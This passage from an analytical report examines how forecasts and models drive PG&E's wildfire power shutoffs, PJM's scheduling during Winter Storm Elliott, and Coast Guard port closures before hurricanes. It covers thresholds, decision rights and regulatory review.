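**Fire-spread simulation.** The ignition model learns from past failures, so it is poor at predicting ignitions from rare causes, such as an animal on a line or debris blown from far away. PG&E therefore also estimates how severe a fire would be if one started for any reason. Its contractor Technosylva uses PG&E's forecasts to simulate more than 100 million fires a day, covering the next five days. Under the 2026 rules, a place qualifies if the simulated flames are longer than 10 feet and the fire advances faster than 30 chains an hour (about 0.4 mph), even if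 an ignition is unlikely.

**Trees and equipment.** Inspectors tag any tree or piece of equipment that needs urgent work. In January 2025, a place that met the minimum fire conditions went on the list if it had an unresolved high-priority tag. By June 2026, PG&E was instead using tags to raise its estimate of catastrophic fire probability, by an amount that depends on how urgent the work is.

The table shows how the two January circuits came out.

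| Step | Machine-learned? | Tejon 1102 | Lamont 1104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | No | 31 mph sustained wind, 6.8% humidity | 25 mph sustained wind, 10.7% humidity |
| Moisture of thin and thicker dead wood | No | 6.1% and 8.9% | 7.7% and 10.4% |
| Fire Potential Index | Yes | 0.225 | 0.098 |
| Catastrophic fire probability (threshold 7) | Yes | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Fire-spread simulation | No, a simulation | 11.4-foot flames, 1.8 mph | 9.9-foot flames, 1.4 mph |
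| Unresolved high-priority tags | No, inspections | Yes | Yes |

Tejon 1102 fell just short of the threshold for catastrophic fire probability, and Lamont 1104 was at a tenth of it. The most likely reason both were on the list is their open tags, perhaps together with the simulated fires. PG&E warns that its staff choose the area from maps rather than circuit by circuit, also look at outside forecasts, and may use their expert judgement to add lines that do not strictly meet the criteria.

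Lamont 1104 would probably have kept its power under the 2026 rules, because its Fire Potential Index was less than half the new minimum. PG&E has updated some of the models since then, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The 2026 rules also require more than 140 map cells of 0.7 km² each, about 98 km² in total, to meet the criteria, so a few isolated danger spots cannot trigger a shutoff.

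PG&E assesses transmission lines in a similar way, tower by tower, with separate models for equipment failure and for trees. Before switching off a line, it must also work with the California Independent System Operator, which runs the state's high-voltage grid, to make sure that losing the line won't cut supply to other utilities or destabilise the grid. Distribution circuits don't need this check, which can take several hours and may change the list of lines to be switched off.

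### Where the threshold of 7 came from

PG&E chose its threshold by testing 68 versions of its shutoff rules on hourly records of past weather, rather than calculating it from costs as the cost–loss rule would require. The tests simulated more than 2,500 shutoffs. PG&E wanted a version that would have shut off power when and where its equipment caused fires in high wind between 2012 and 2020, without cutting off too many customers too often. It concluded that the chosen rules could have prevented the Camp, Tubbs, Nuns, Atlas, Kincade and Zogg fires if it had used them since 2012.

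PG&E chose the rules because they caught those fires, so catching them is no evidence that the rules will catch the next one. Testing that would require fires from later years. PG&E also checked the rules against National Weather Service warnings, a 31-year calendar of the dry northerly winds known as Diablo winds, and days with hardly any weather damage. These checks show that the rules pick out dry, windy days and mostly exclude calm ones, but they cannot show whether 7 is a better threshold than 5 or 10.

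By June 2026 the threshold was 6. PG&E had also retrained the ignition model and changed how it treated tags, so the new threshold doesn't necessarily mean the company had become more cautious. A score of 6 from the new system may correspond to more dangerous conditions than a 7 from the old one. To find out, a reviewer would have to run both versions on the same days and compare the shutoffs.

Shutoffs also complicate retraining. PG&E gives recent years more weight so that the ignition model reflects newly insulated lines and trimmed trees. But a line without power can't start a fire, so each successful shutoff removes a dangerous day from the ignition record. If PG&E doesn't correct for this, the model may come to underestimate the danger where shutoffs have been most useful.

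### Comparing the fire with the shutoff

A shutoff can also kill people, for example when medical equipment loses power. PG&E therefore compares the danger of a wildfire with the danger of a shutoff for each power line, and California's utility regulator has required it to do so since 2021.

To estimate the harm from a fire, PG&E takes the largest number of people and buildings that the simulated fires reach. It estimates deaths from the number of people, using a ratio based on National Fire Protection Association data, and financial losses from the number of buildings, using an average cost per building burned. To estimate the harm from a shutoff, it multiplies the number of customers by the expected length of the outage. It then estimates deaths from that total, using a rate based on its own shutoffs of 2019 to 2021 and on large blackouts such as the one in New York in 2003. It adds the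 disruption itself and a financial cost per customer, with extra weight for people who depend on electricity for their health. A formula turns each set of estimates into a single score, and PG&E divides the fire score by the shutoff score.

If the ratio is above one, PG&E considers the shutoff's benefit greater than its harm, and if it is below one, the shutoff may do more harm than good. The result is not binding in either case. The simulations cover only the first eight hours of a fire and can greatly understate the damage, so PG&E's chief meteorologist on duty may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below one.

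In January 2025 every line passed easily. Tejon 1102 scored 26.8 for fire and 0.4 for the shutoff, a ratio of 67. Lamont 1104 scored 49.5 and 2.4, a ratio of about 21. The lowest ratio was 8.5, for one of the transmission lines. In June 2026 every circuit on the list also passed.

The reason may be that the ratio leaves out the probability that a fire starts. The inputs that PG&E lists for the January comparison describe only how bad a fire would be. In the terms of the cost–loss rule, PG&E divided the loss, L, by the cost, C, without multiplying by the probability, p. A worst-case fire in dry hills will nearly always be worse than a day without electricity, so a ratio above one is little help in deciding whether to act.

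PG&E's own figures allow a rough version of the missing step, if the scores are treated as measures of harm. A shutoff would then be worthwhile when the probability of a catastrophic fire exceeds 0.4/26.8, or 1.5%, for Tejon 1102 and 4.8% for Lamont 1104. The highest probabilities on the two circuits were 0.68% and 0.07%, well below these thresholds. But those probabilities are for a single hour in a single place, and the risk accumulates over the night and along the circuit. If Tejon 1102 had faced its peak probability in just three independent hours, the total would have been about 2%, enough to justify the shutoff. Lamont 1104 would have needed about 68 such hours or places. However, both thresholds are too low because they assume a worst-case fire. The published figures are not enough to determine whether either shutoff was justified, though the one on Lamont 1104 looks much more doubtful.

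The shutoff scores are hard to follow too. Tejon 1102, with 573 customers, had the same score as transmission lines with one or two customers, while Lamont 1104, with five, had a score six times as high. The tool uses forecast customer numbers, and PG&E used switches to keep power on for about 478 customers on the two circuits, which may explain part of the difference. By June 2026 PG&E had moved to a newer cost–benefit method that the regulator prescribes, but it still used a ratio of one as the threshold.

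### Who gives the order

PG&E holds four of the five decision rights, and different people within the company exercise them.

1. **Choose the model.** PG&E's meteorology and fire science team develops the ignition and fire-potential models and runs the weather model. Technosylva supplies the fire simulation.
2. **Set the threshold.** PG&E sets it and has to explain it to the regulator.
3. **Order the action.** A senior manager called the Officer-in-Charge approves the final list of lines and authorises the shutoff.
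4. **Override the forecast.** The Officer-in-Charge can go ahead or stop whatever the models and the ratio indicate.
5. **Review the decision.** The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, reviews each shutoff afterwards, starting from a report that PG&E writes.

PG&E has an Officer-in-Charge only for power shutoffs. For other emergencies it relies on the traditional command structure in its *Company Emergency Response Plan* (2025), in which a commander heads an emergency operations centre. According to the 2024 annex, PG&E added the post above the commander to make higher management accountable for a decision with such large effects, and to have someone who could decide quickly as the weather changed. This officer still makes the final decision, according to the June 2026 report.

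The commander carries out the Officer-in-Charge's decisions and runs everything else, including crew safety and contact with other organisations. The Meteorologist-in-Charge summarises the forecasts and the views of federal forecasters, and recommends which power lines to shut off, but doesn't give the order. This means the person who knows most about the forecast isn't the one who weighs it against the harm of an outage.

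The annex labels the officer's main decisions with letters. In Decision B, the officer approves the first list of lines, which determines whom PG&E warns. In Decision D, the officer reviews the comparison of fire and shutoff risk, approves the final list and authorises the shutoff. Decision F is the "all-clear", which allows crews to inspect the lines and restore power. The officer leaves decisions about notifying customers to the commander, and can also let the commander adjust the list if the weather changes suddenly. The commander may then decide whether the last few customers lose power, even though PG&E created the officer's post to make someone accountable for that decision.

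PG&E's staff rely less on the models as the wind approaches. From about 12 hours before the planned shutoff, they turn to live measurements, cameras and observers sent to the lines. They meet repeatedly to confirm, delay or cancel the shutoff for each area.

### What happened on 20 January

On Friday 17 January, weather models showed Santa Ana winds, dry desert winds that blow towards the southern California coast, reaching Kern County on the 20th. PG&E's meteorologists met the emergency planners and the commander, and the emergency centre opened at 3 p.m. PG&E drew up its first list of lines and started warning local officials the same day, before federal forecasters began to highlight the danger on the 18th.

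PG&E switched off Tejon 1102 at 1:14 p.m. on the 20th, the transmission lines six minutes later, and Lamont 1104 at 7:21 p.m. The first all-clear came at 10:49 the next morning. Crews finished restoring Tejon 1102 at 2:17 p.m., about 25 hours after it was shut off. The 583 customers included 26 households registered as needing electricity for medical reasons and 33 critical facilities.

The weather forecast was good. On Tejon 1102, PG&E forecast sustained wind of 31 mph and its stations measured 32 mph, with gusts up to 47 mph. On Lamont 1104, it forecast 25 mph and the stations measured 29 mph, with gusts up to 40 mph. Humidity was within one percentage point of the forecast on both. A better wind forecast would hardly have changed anything, so any doubt about this shutoff concerns the threshold and the fire models.

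PG&E argues that its shutoffs consistently take place where public authorities have also identified extreme fire danger. Its table supports this for Tejon 1102, which lay within a federal fire-weather outlook and a federal notice of high fire risk, but not a Red Flag Warning, the National Weather Service's main alert for fire weather. The table lists no federal warning for Lamont 1104.

Before restoring power, crews inspected the lines and found no damage and no branches across the wires. Under the cost–loss rule, this finding doesn't make the shutoff a mistake, but it doesn't support the decision either.

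On 10 and 11 June 2026, PG&E cut power to 4,256 customers in eight counties. Crews found five cases of wind damage, including a broken wire and a broken insulator, and PG&E then simulated the fires that could have started at those points. The damage shows that the wind was strong enough to break equipment on lines that would otherwise have been live. The simulations are weaker evidence, because each assumes that the broken part would have started a fire, and most outages don't start one.

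### Edison's simpler threshold

Southern California Edison has relied more directly on wind speed. Once its fire index is high enough, it has typically considered a shutoff at sustained winds of about 31 mph or gusts of about 46 mph. Where it has replaced bare wires with insulated ones, the usual thresholds have been about 40 and 58 mph. Edison sets thresholds for each circuit, and its staff lower them when they know of a fault on the line or when so many circuits are in danger that they need more time to deal with them all.

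The winds measured on Tejon 1102 would have just passed Edison's usual threshold for bare wires, but those on Lamont 1104 would not have. Anyone with a weather station can check whether the wind has passed a threshold. Outsiders can't recalculate PG&E's score, but it accounts for trees, the age of poles and the dryness of the vegetation, which wind speed alone cannot capture. Edison's staff account for some of these factors by hand when they lower a threshold. Those adjustments deserve as much scrutiny as the published figures because they determine which customers lose power in moderate wind.

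The two utilities' territories also overlap in places. In January 2025, six of Edison's business customers received their power through PG&E's Tejon circuit. PG&E decided whether to shut off their power, and Edison had to warn them.

### What the regulator does

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) lets utilities decide when to cut power. In 2012 it recognised San Diego Gas & Electric's authority to do so for public safety, and in 2018 it extended this policy to the state's other large private utilities in Resolution ESRB-8. According to PG&E's summary of the resolution, a shutoff rests on the utility's "best judgment", and the utility should consider how dry the vegetation is, the local weather, fires already burning and the firefighters available. The resolution sets no wind speed or probability at which a utility must cut power.

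The CPUC has since added rules for how utilities carry out shutoffs. Its decisions from 2019 to 2021 cover warnings to customers, help for people with disabilities, and centres where people can charge phones and medical devices. They also require utilities to explain which alternatives they considered and why the benefit of the shutoff outweighed the harm.

PG&E filed its report on the January shutoff two weeks after the event, and a senior vice president vouched for it under penalty of perjury. Anyone may send the CPUC comments on such a report. The company must include the forecast and measured weather for each circuit and examine whether its thresholds were adequate and correctly applied, and PG&E found that they were. The only lesson it listed was that an email notifying the CPUC of the shutoff had gone to a mistyped address. Both distribution circuits were below the threshold for catastrophic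 fire probability, and PG&E addressed this with a general note on how staff draw up the list.

Utilities' reports have had a new template since 1 May 2026. It includes a comparison of the threshold, the forecast and the actual reading for each circuit, which should make exceptions like Lamont 1104 easier to spot. PG&E asked the CPUC to clarify the new questions and answered them in June based on its own understanding.

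The CPUC can also impose penalties. In 2021 it penalised PG&E $106 million for how it carried out the shutoffs in autumn 2019. That total included $86 million in credits the company had already given customers. The violations concerned how PG&E informed people. Its website failed, its maps were wrong, and many customers lost power without notice. The penalty gave PG&E a strong reason to improve its warnings, but it did not establish how severe the forecast weather must be to justify a shutoff.

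A second state body, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, reviews the utilities' wildfire plans in advance. In February 2026, it approved PG&E's three-year plan after 30 days of public comment, according to *Energy Safety Issues Approval of Pacific Gas and Electric’s 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation* (2026). Under that plan, PG&E will use machine learning to find equipment that needs repair or replacement. An unrepaired fault makes a shutoff more likely, so such a model could affect who loses power even though it doesn't predict weather or fire.

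### Should the utility decide?

The best reason for letting the utility order shutoffs is that PG&E knows which trees it hasn't trimmed and which switches can isolate part of a circuit. In January 2025 it used that knowledge to keep the power on for almost as many customers as it cut off. Its staff also watch the wind until the last moment and can still cancel a shutoff. A regulator who had to approve each shutoff would need the same information just as quickly, and would probably rely on the utility's meteorologists to get it.

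Letting the utility decide when to cut power also makes it easier to hold the utility responsible for the result. California courts can hold a utility liable for a fire its equipment starts, even if the utility wasn't negligent. If a state official had ordered the power kept on, the utility would have a good argument that someone else should pay.

But the same liability may lead a utility to cut power too readily. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because of wildfire claims, whereas customers bear most of the losses from an unnecessary shutoff. The Officer-in-Charge works for PG&E, which a fire could ruin. The company's comparison tool is supposed to account for customers' losses, but it can't do much to limit shutoffs when every line passes its ratio test.

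Maintenance creates a second conflict of interest for PG&E. An overdue repair could by itself put a neighbourhood on the January list, and under the 2026 rules it still raises the score. Cutting power to a line with a damaged tree beside it is sensible, but customers then lose power partly because PG&E has not yet done its work, and the company can use a shutoff to manage a danger it was responsible for removing.

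These conflicts can also discourage shutoffs. A utility may leave the power on because it worries about angry customers and politicians, or because it doubts a forecast. PacifiCorp left the power on in Oregon in 2020 and faced lawsuits over the fires that followed. Taking away the utility's discretion to cut power would not prevent that error.

The CPUC could instead decide whose losses count and what probability justifies a shutoff, while the Officer-in-Charge kept the right to give the order and to depart from the models. The CPUC already prescribes the method for comparing costs and benefits. To go further, it would need each utility to report the probability of a catastrophic fire over the whole line and the whole period of the shutoff, and to test the fire models on years not used to build them. The officer could still cut power below the threshold when an observer reported branches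 flying into the wires, but would have to record that as an override and give the reason.

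## Scheduling power stations in Winter Storm Elliott

Grid operators have to match the supply of electricity to demand from moment to moment, but many power stations take hours to start. An operator therefore decides a day ahead which stations should be ready, and in winter the choice depends on how cold it expects the next day to be. It may have to cut off customers if it underestimates demand, while an overestimate leads it to start power stations that nobody needs.

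PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity market in a region stretching from Illinois to New Jersey. During Winter Storm Elliott, on 23 and 24 December 2022, PJM's forecasts of peak demand were more than 9,000 MW too low, about the output of nine large generating units. Nearly a quarter of the region's generating capacity also failed. PJM came close to cutting off customers but did not have to.

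### From the weather forecast to the schedule

Three vendors sent PJM hourly forecasts for 28 weather stations, starting six days ahead. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), its staff averaged the three forecasts, giving more weight to the vendors with better results. Impact models then estimated hourly electricity demand from the weather forecast, the day of the week and the holiday calendar.

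These demand models were machine-learned. PJM's event report mentions only that PJM trained them on three years of past data, but its training slides describe them as neural networks and pattern-matching programs (PJM, 2023). The slides also call the hourly demand forecast one of PJM's first uses of machine learning. *Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Anastasio, 2020) listed the same networks almost three years before the storm. One works from temperature, another from a measure of how warm or cold the air feels, and two are meant for sudden changes in the weather. The pattern-matching programs search for past days with similar weather. *A Practitioner's Guide to Short-term Load Forecast Modeling*, by Itron, which sells forecasting software to the industry, counts neural networks among the industry's standard techniques.

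PJM does not identify the weather models its vendors used. The main public forecasting centres did not yet run machine-learned global models, so the underlying global forecasts were almost certainly physics-based. The vendors may have added learned corrections for local conditions.

PJM's forecasters then adjusted the demand forecast by hand. Each day they checked how accurate each model had been recently and whether it tended to forecast too high or too low, and advised the dispatchers, who run the control room, on what to change. The two groups settled the next day's forecast together. Before a holiday, the forecasters also looked up the models' errors on the same holiday in earlier years and corrected for them.

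The day-ahead market, not PJM's forecast, determines the main schedule of power stations. Companies that supply customers bid for the electricity they expect to need, traders add purely financial bids, and generator owners offer their output. PJM selects the cheapest combination that the transmission lines can carry. Afterwards, in a step called the Reliability Assessment Commitment, PJM schedules more capacity if the market has not scheduled enough to meet PJM's own forecast plus reserves.

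| Step | Who can change it | Machine-learned in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | The vendors. PJM can change the weight it gives each one | Probably not, apart from possible local corrections |
| Demand forecast | PJM's forecasters and dispatchers | Yes, then adjusted by hand |
| Day-ahead schedule | Buyers and sellers, through their bids | No |
| Extra capacity and reserves | PJM | No |
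| Reported condition of each power station | Its owner | No |

The reserve margin is PJM's expected capacity minus its forecast peak demand. For 23 December, the market scheduled 133,165 MW of generation, enough for customers, exports and losses in the wires, and the same power stations could produce 5,474 MW more. PJM scheduled another 3,168 MW. Owners also reported about 16,000 MW of idle combustion turbines, which can start at short notice. The total of about 158,000 MW exceeded the forecast peak of 127,000 MW by about 31,000 MW, but half of that margin came from turbines not yet scheduled to run.

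### Why the demand forecast was too low

On Monday 19 December, PJM's forecasters warned its dispatchers of blizzards and extreme cold, and the next day PJM told power stations in the west of its region to prepare. On Thursday the forecasters and dispatchers raised the forecast peak for the 23rd from 124,600 to 127,000 MW. The increase covered only about a fifth of the eventual gap between the earlier forecast and the actual peak.

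| | 23 December | 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 126,968 MW | 121,723 MW |
| Actual peak | 136,010 MW | 131,113 MW |
| Forecast too low by | 9,042 MW (6.6%) | 9,390 MW (7.2%) |

The actual peaks include demand that customers cut at PJM's request. The figure for the 24th is less certain, because PJM's report also mentions an evening peak of about 136,000 MW that day.

PJM trained the models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, a period without comparable cold. The storm brought strong wind, ice and a rapid fall in temperature, all unusually early in the winter. In parts of the region the temperature fell by 29°F in 12 hours, according to S&P Global (2023). PJM's previous record, a fall of 22°F in 2014, predated the training data. Two of the neural networks were designed for sudden changes in the weather, but their training data included no change this large.

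The holiday made the forecast harder. Christmas Eve had not fallen on a Saturday since 2016. PJM had tended to forecast too much demand around Christmas in earlier years, so its staff had changed their methods. When they began the next day's forecast on the 23rd, demand was below expectations. They concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would keep doing so on the 24th. But the cold front was still moving into the region, and demand rose rapidly through the afternoon.

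The forecast peak for the 24th fell from a preliminary 124,000 MW to 121,723 MW, which was further from the actual peak. Some of this change may have come from the models' hourly updates rather than from the staff. Paul Sotkiewicz, in slides on PJM's performance, calculates that the 5:45 a.m. forecast on the 23rd was 8.62% too low for 8 a.m. on the 24th. The staff knew about the storm and could change the forecast, but they did not correct it. Their experience of earlier Christmases probably led them to make the same mistake as the models.

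PJM's planners had expected an even chance that the winter's highest demand would exceed about 136,000 MW, so a peak of that size was not extraordinary. The daily models failed to predict that it would come two days before Christmas. PJM could have used the seasonal figure as a warning that its forecast for an exceptionally cold day looked low.

PJM has also tried to show how uncertain a demand forecast is by running neural networks with the forecast temperature a couple of degrees higher and lower, as Anastasio describes in PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*. By PJM's estimates, one degree Fahrenheit changes demand by at most about 2,600 MW, on hot days. A two-degree error would therefore account for no more than about 5,200 MW, well short of the error on either day. The method tests the effect of errors in the temperature forecast, but not of errors that arise because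 the demand model was trained on no similar days.

Other grid operators had similar trouble. MISO, PJM's neighbour to the west, forecast a peak of 100,033 MW for the 23rd, but the actual peak was 105,916 MW. Its data from past Decembers included no day with temperatures close to those expected. But New England's peak forecast was accurate. A spokesman for its grid operator suggested that fewer homes there have electric heating and that the cold may have been less unusual for the region.

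ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, upgraded its main forecasting system, supplied by Itron, on 6 December. Just before the storm, ERCOT found that the upgraded system counted the effect of the holidays twice. Itron denied that its software was at fault and said ERCOT had used other forecasts because ERCOT hadn't had time to test the changes thoroughly. The models in ERCOT's backup system, from General Electric, could use only one provider's weather forecast. An ERCOT forecaster said the backup system made larger errors than the Itron models would have. ERCOT expected demand to peak at 67,775 MW on 22 December, but it reached 73,658 MW.

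The right to reject a model is of little use if the alternative is worse. The choice of supplier matters beyond Texas because Itron's software forecasts about 65% of peak demand across the nine North American grid operators.

### The generators that failed

The error in the demand forecast was smaller than the loss of generation. PJM began the 23rd with 12,000 MW of unplanned outages and expected more, because 5 to 10% of capacity had typically failed in bitter cold in recent years. By the next morning, 24% of capacity had failed.

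| Hour ending | Demand | Generator outages |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 5 a.m. | 88,237 MW | 13,449 MW |
| 1 p.m. | 115,048 MW | 24,032 MW |
| 4 p.m. | 119,375 MW | 28,351 MW |
| 6 p.m. | 130,856 MW | 33,040 MW |
| 10 p.m. | 133,096 MW | 36,054 MW |
| 24 December, 6 a.m. | 122,172 MW | 46,036 MW |

About 70% of the lost capacity ran on gas. Equipment froze or broke, and gas wells and processing plants also failed in the cold. For 92% of the outages, owners told PJM less than an hour beforehand or only after the failure. PJM's scheduling tools rely on what owners report about their power stations, so they kept counting capacity that was unavailable.

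A perfect demand forecast would probably not have prevented the emergency. If PJM had expected a peak of 136,000 MW, it would still have appeared to have about 22,000 MW to spare on the 23rd. It might have called on about 3,000 MW from slow-starting stations and recalled 1,692 MW from maintenance. The recall required 72 hours' notice, so PJM would have had to order it by the evening of the 20th to have the capacity in time for the evening peak. Together these measures would have covered about half of the error in the demand forecast, if the stations worked.

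With a higher demand forecast, PJM could also have started more idle units early and learned sooner which ones it could not count on. Of the units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5% suffered a forced outage. But the high failure rate is a reason to test idle generators before severe cold, whatever the demand forecast.

### What the control room could order

PJM has the authority to declare an emergency and direct its members' operations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards, certifies the people who run control rooms like PJM's. One NERC standard defines the levels of an energy emergency. At level 1, all available generation is in use or soon will be. At level 2, the operator reduces demand through special measures. At level 3, the operator is cutting off ordinary customers or is about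 to.

After 4 p.m. on the 23rd, the dispatchers began cutting exports to neighbouring grids. At 5:30 p.m. they declared level 2, ordered generators to exceed their normal maximum output, and called on customers who had agreed to reduce their demand in an emergency. The companies that manage those customers had estimated a reduction of 4,336 MW, but PJM later found that it had received about 1,100 MW. The next morning it expected about 7,400 MW and received about 2,400 MW. The dispatchers were therefore working with wrong estimates of demand, generation and emergency savings, of which only the demand estimate came from machine-learned models.

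Overnight demand was so high that PJM could not refill its pumped-storage reservoirs, which generate electricity when water flows back down. PJM had also limited its cuts to exports during the night because its southern neighbours were in serious trouble, which left less electricity for pumping. At 7:30 a.m. on the 24th, its managers told the companies that own the transmission lines to be ready to cut off customers. PJM did not need to take the next two steps, which would have been to lower the voltage, cutting demand by about 1.3%, and then to order the disconnections.

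PJM's emergency manual lets dispatchers take these steps in whatever order reliability requires. They considered telling every available resource to start at once but decided against it, partly because it would have emptied the reservoirs. The manual's 10°F threshold for a cold-weather alert is a general guide. A forecast can prompt an alert or extra reserves, but under these procedures no automated forecast requires dispatchers to cut off customers or forbids them from doing so.

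Other rules do constrain them. A NERC standard gives PJM 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand after a large generator fails. On the evening of the 23rd, PJM took 15 minutes and 52 seconds, and had to discuss with ReliabilityFirst, a regional enforcement body, whether an exception applied. On the 24th, it also needed an emergency order from the US Department of Energy to let generators exceed their pollution limits.

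The decision rights were divided as follows:

1. Choose the model. PJM's forecasters chose the demand models and how to combine them. The vendors chose the weather models.
2. Set the threshold. PJM sets reserve levels and the conditions for alerts, within NERC's standards. Its members discuss and endorse changes to the operating manuals.
3. Order the action. The dispatchers could schedule extra generators, cut exports and order transmission companies to cut off customers.
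4. Override the forecast. The forecasters and dispatchers adjusted it together the day before, and the dispatchers could change it at any time.
5. Review the decision. PJM reviewed its own performance. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national energy regulator, and NERC held a joint inquiry.

PJM's internal review covered what happened and why, but deliberately not who was to blame, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023). Leaving out blame may make staff more willing to admit mistakes, but the public then needs someone outside PJM to judge whether a particular decision was reasonable.

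### Who bore the cost

Generator owners faced the largest penalties. PJM pays many of them in advance to be available in an emergency and charges them if they fall short. It measured their performance from its declaration of level 2. The charges totalled $1.8 billion, 99.8% of them for generation. Some owners disputed them, and settlement talks were under way in July 2023. The charges were for failing to deliver electricity, not for the error in the demand forecast.

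Customers outside PJM's region also suffered. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) reports that PJM stopped 400 MW of exports to the Kentucky utility LG&E/KU at 4:29 p.m. on the 23rd. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) replaced the full amount, but by 6 p.m. could no longer spare it. LG&E/KU, which had also lost some of its own generation, began cutting off more than 300 MW of demand at 5:58 p.m. Utilities across the south-east cut off more than 5,400 MW in total at different times, the largest deliberate cut on record in the eastern grid.

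PJM was entitled to put its own customers first, and it had helped its neighbours for as long as it thought it could. Its exports to TVA probably prevented further cuts there. But customers in Kentucky had no part in PJM's forecast or its decision about exports. A reserve margin that looks adequate for one region may be too small for neighbours that rely on the same generators.

### What PJM changed afterwards

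By December 2023 PJM had strengthened its forecasting staff and introduced a procedure for identifying days when extreme weather might make the demand forecast less accurate. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024), it also runs its planners' model, which uses a different method and draws on a longer history, alongside the daily models. This makes it less likely that every model will lack a comparable day in its data, but someone still has to decide which forecast to rely on when they differ.

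PJM also reviewed the conditions under which it schedules extra reserves, considering the risk that generators fail or gas pipelines restrict supply. It was still developing a trigger based on the temperatures at which power stations stop working. Generator owners became able to update their stations' operating limits during the day. In November 2023, according to RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Elliott*, a PJM committee recommended high reserve targets for the winter because the data now included the storm. Elliott therefore affected later decisions through the reserve rules as well as the forecasting models.

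The first test of the new procedures came in a January 2024 storm. PJM's demand forecasts were consistently within 3% of the peaks, according to *Weekly Power Outlet US* (2024), a newsletter from the consultancy AESI. Forced outages peaked at 16,119 MW, compared with as much as 46,000 MW during Elliott, PA Environment Daily (2024) reported. But the January storm covered less of PJM's region and gas supplies held up better, so the results do not show how much the new procedures contributed. In PJM's *Rising Demand, Retiring Resources Tighten Reserves and Heighten Risk*, its head of operations, Michael Bryson, credited the changes with improving generator performance but called a repeat of Elliott a "very real" possibility.

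### The storm of January 2026 and current forecasts

In late January 2026, another winter storm brought some of the highest demand PJM had ever met. *Load forecast error*, from the trade publication RTO Insider, reports that PJM's demand forecasts were too high this time, again with relatively large errors. By comparison, PJM had reported an average error of 1.17% in its forecasts of hourly peaks for November 2025.

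Overestimating demand is usually safer than underestimating it. Under the cost–loss rule, an operator should accept many unnecessary generator start-ups to avoid a small chance of cutting off customers. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy told S&P Global after Elliott that grid operators typically overestimate demand for this reason. The extra generators cost money, and a habitual overestimate can hide how much reserve an operator has chosen to hold. PJM could make that choice clearer by publishing its best estimate of demand and its safety margin separately.

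NOAA and ECMWF were both running machine-learned weather models by then, but PJM's error is not evidence for or against them, because it could have come from the vendors' temperatures, the demand models or cautious staff. To tell these causes apart, a reviewer would need the vendors' original weather forecasts and the demand forecast before anyone adjusted it.

Grid operators also need forecasts of wind and solar power. PJM estimates the output of rooftop solar panels, which reduces demand on the grid, and includes it in the hourly demand forecast. Its staff use tools that warn of ice on wind turbines or of wind strong enough to make them shut down. Such a shutdown can remove generation just when a storm raises demand.

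Companies now sell rival demand forecasts for PJM's region to traders and utilities. Atmospheric G2's *AG2 PJM Load Forecast* (2026) describes a product that combines ensembles from several physics-based weather models and uses machine learning to convert the weather into demand. The product's "AI" is therefore mainly in the impact model, as it was at PJM in 2022. Atmospheric G2's *PJM by AG2* claims an 18.7% improvement over PJM's own model, based on the company's own evaluation. Another vendor, Enverus, claims its demand forecast was more accurate and more profitable for traders after a major storm in the last week of January.

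Neither claim is independent evidence, and a trader's needs differ from a grid operator's. A trader can profit from a forecast that is slightly better on most days even if it fails badly once in a winter, but a grid operator may have to cut off customers on that one day. Alison Silverstein, a consultant formerly at FERC, made a similar objection to the industry's usual measure, the average percentage error. She told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses", and pointed out that the industry had no standard for how accurate a demand forecast should be.

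## Closing ports before hurricanes

A ship that breaks its moorings in a hurricane can sink in the channel and keep a port shut long after the storm passes. Ports therefore send ships away and close before the wind arrives. They have to start preparing about three days ahead, because a large ship needs time to finish loading and get clear of the storm. If the storm then turns away, the port and its customers have lost trade unnecessarily.

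PG&E and PJM choose the forecasts they act on, but the closing of an American port depends on two public agencies. The National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of the National Weather Service, makes the forecast, and a Coast Guard officer called the Captain of the Port orders the closure. In 2025 the Center's forecasters used machine-learned weather models in their daily work for the first time. Hurricane Melissa, the worst storm of that season, struck Jamaica and Cuba rather than the United States, but the Center forecasts for nearly 30 countries. Its published discussions of Melissa show what its forecasters did when the new models disagreed with the old ones.

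### From the forecast to the closed harbour

Google DeepMind developed the most important of the new models, WeatherNext, in partnership with the Center. Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026) explains that the company trained it on decades of global weather data and on specialised data about tropical cyclones. The model produces an ensemble of 50 forecasts. The Center's forecasters look at both the spread and the average of the 50, and the Center scores the average.

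They compare it with physics-based models, including ECMWF's global model, NOAA's Global Forecast System (GFS) and two regional hurricane models, HAFS-A and HAFS-B. They also use consensus forecasts, which combine several models. One of these, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects its recurring errors.

The Center issues a forecast every six hours, three hours after the observation time it is based on. The GFS run for that time finishes about an hour too late, so forecasters use the previous run and shift it to match the storm's latest position and strength. The Center's annual *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores only forecasts that were ready in time, including shifted ones.

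The official forecast gives the storm's position and strongest sustained wind at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. It also shows how far winds of various strengths will extend from the centre. A forecaster at the Center writes it using their own judgement, with models as guidance. Some of these models are machine-learned, and they are the only machine-learned part of the chain.

The Captain of the Port uses the National Weather Service's forecast to set one of four port conditions. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Port Conditions* defines each condition by how soon sustained gale-force winds (39 to 54 mph) are expected to reach the Captain's zone. The Florida Ports Council's *Hurricane season port conditions and categories* explains what each condition means for shipping.

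| Condition | Gale-force wind expected within | State of the port |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskey | 72 hours | Open |
| X-Ray | 48 hours | Open |
| Yankee | 24 hours | Closed to inbound ships, with controls on movement inside |
| Zulu | 12 hours | Closed |

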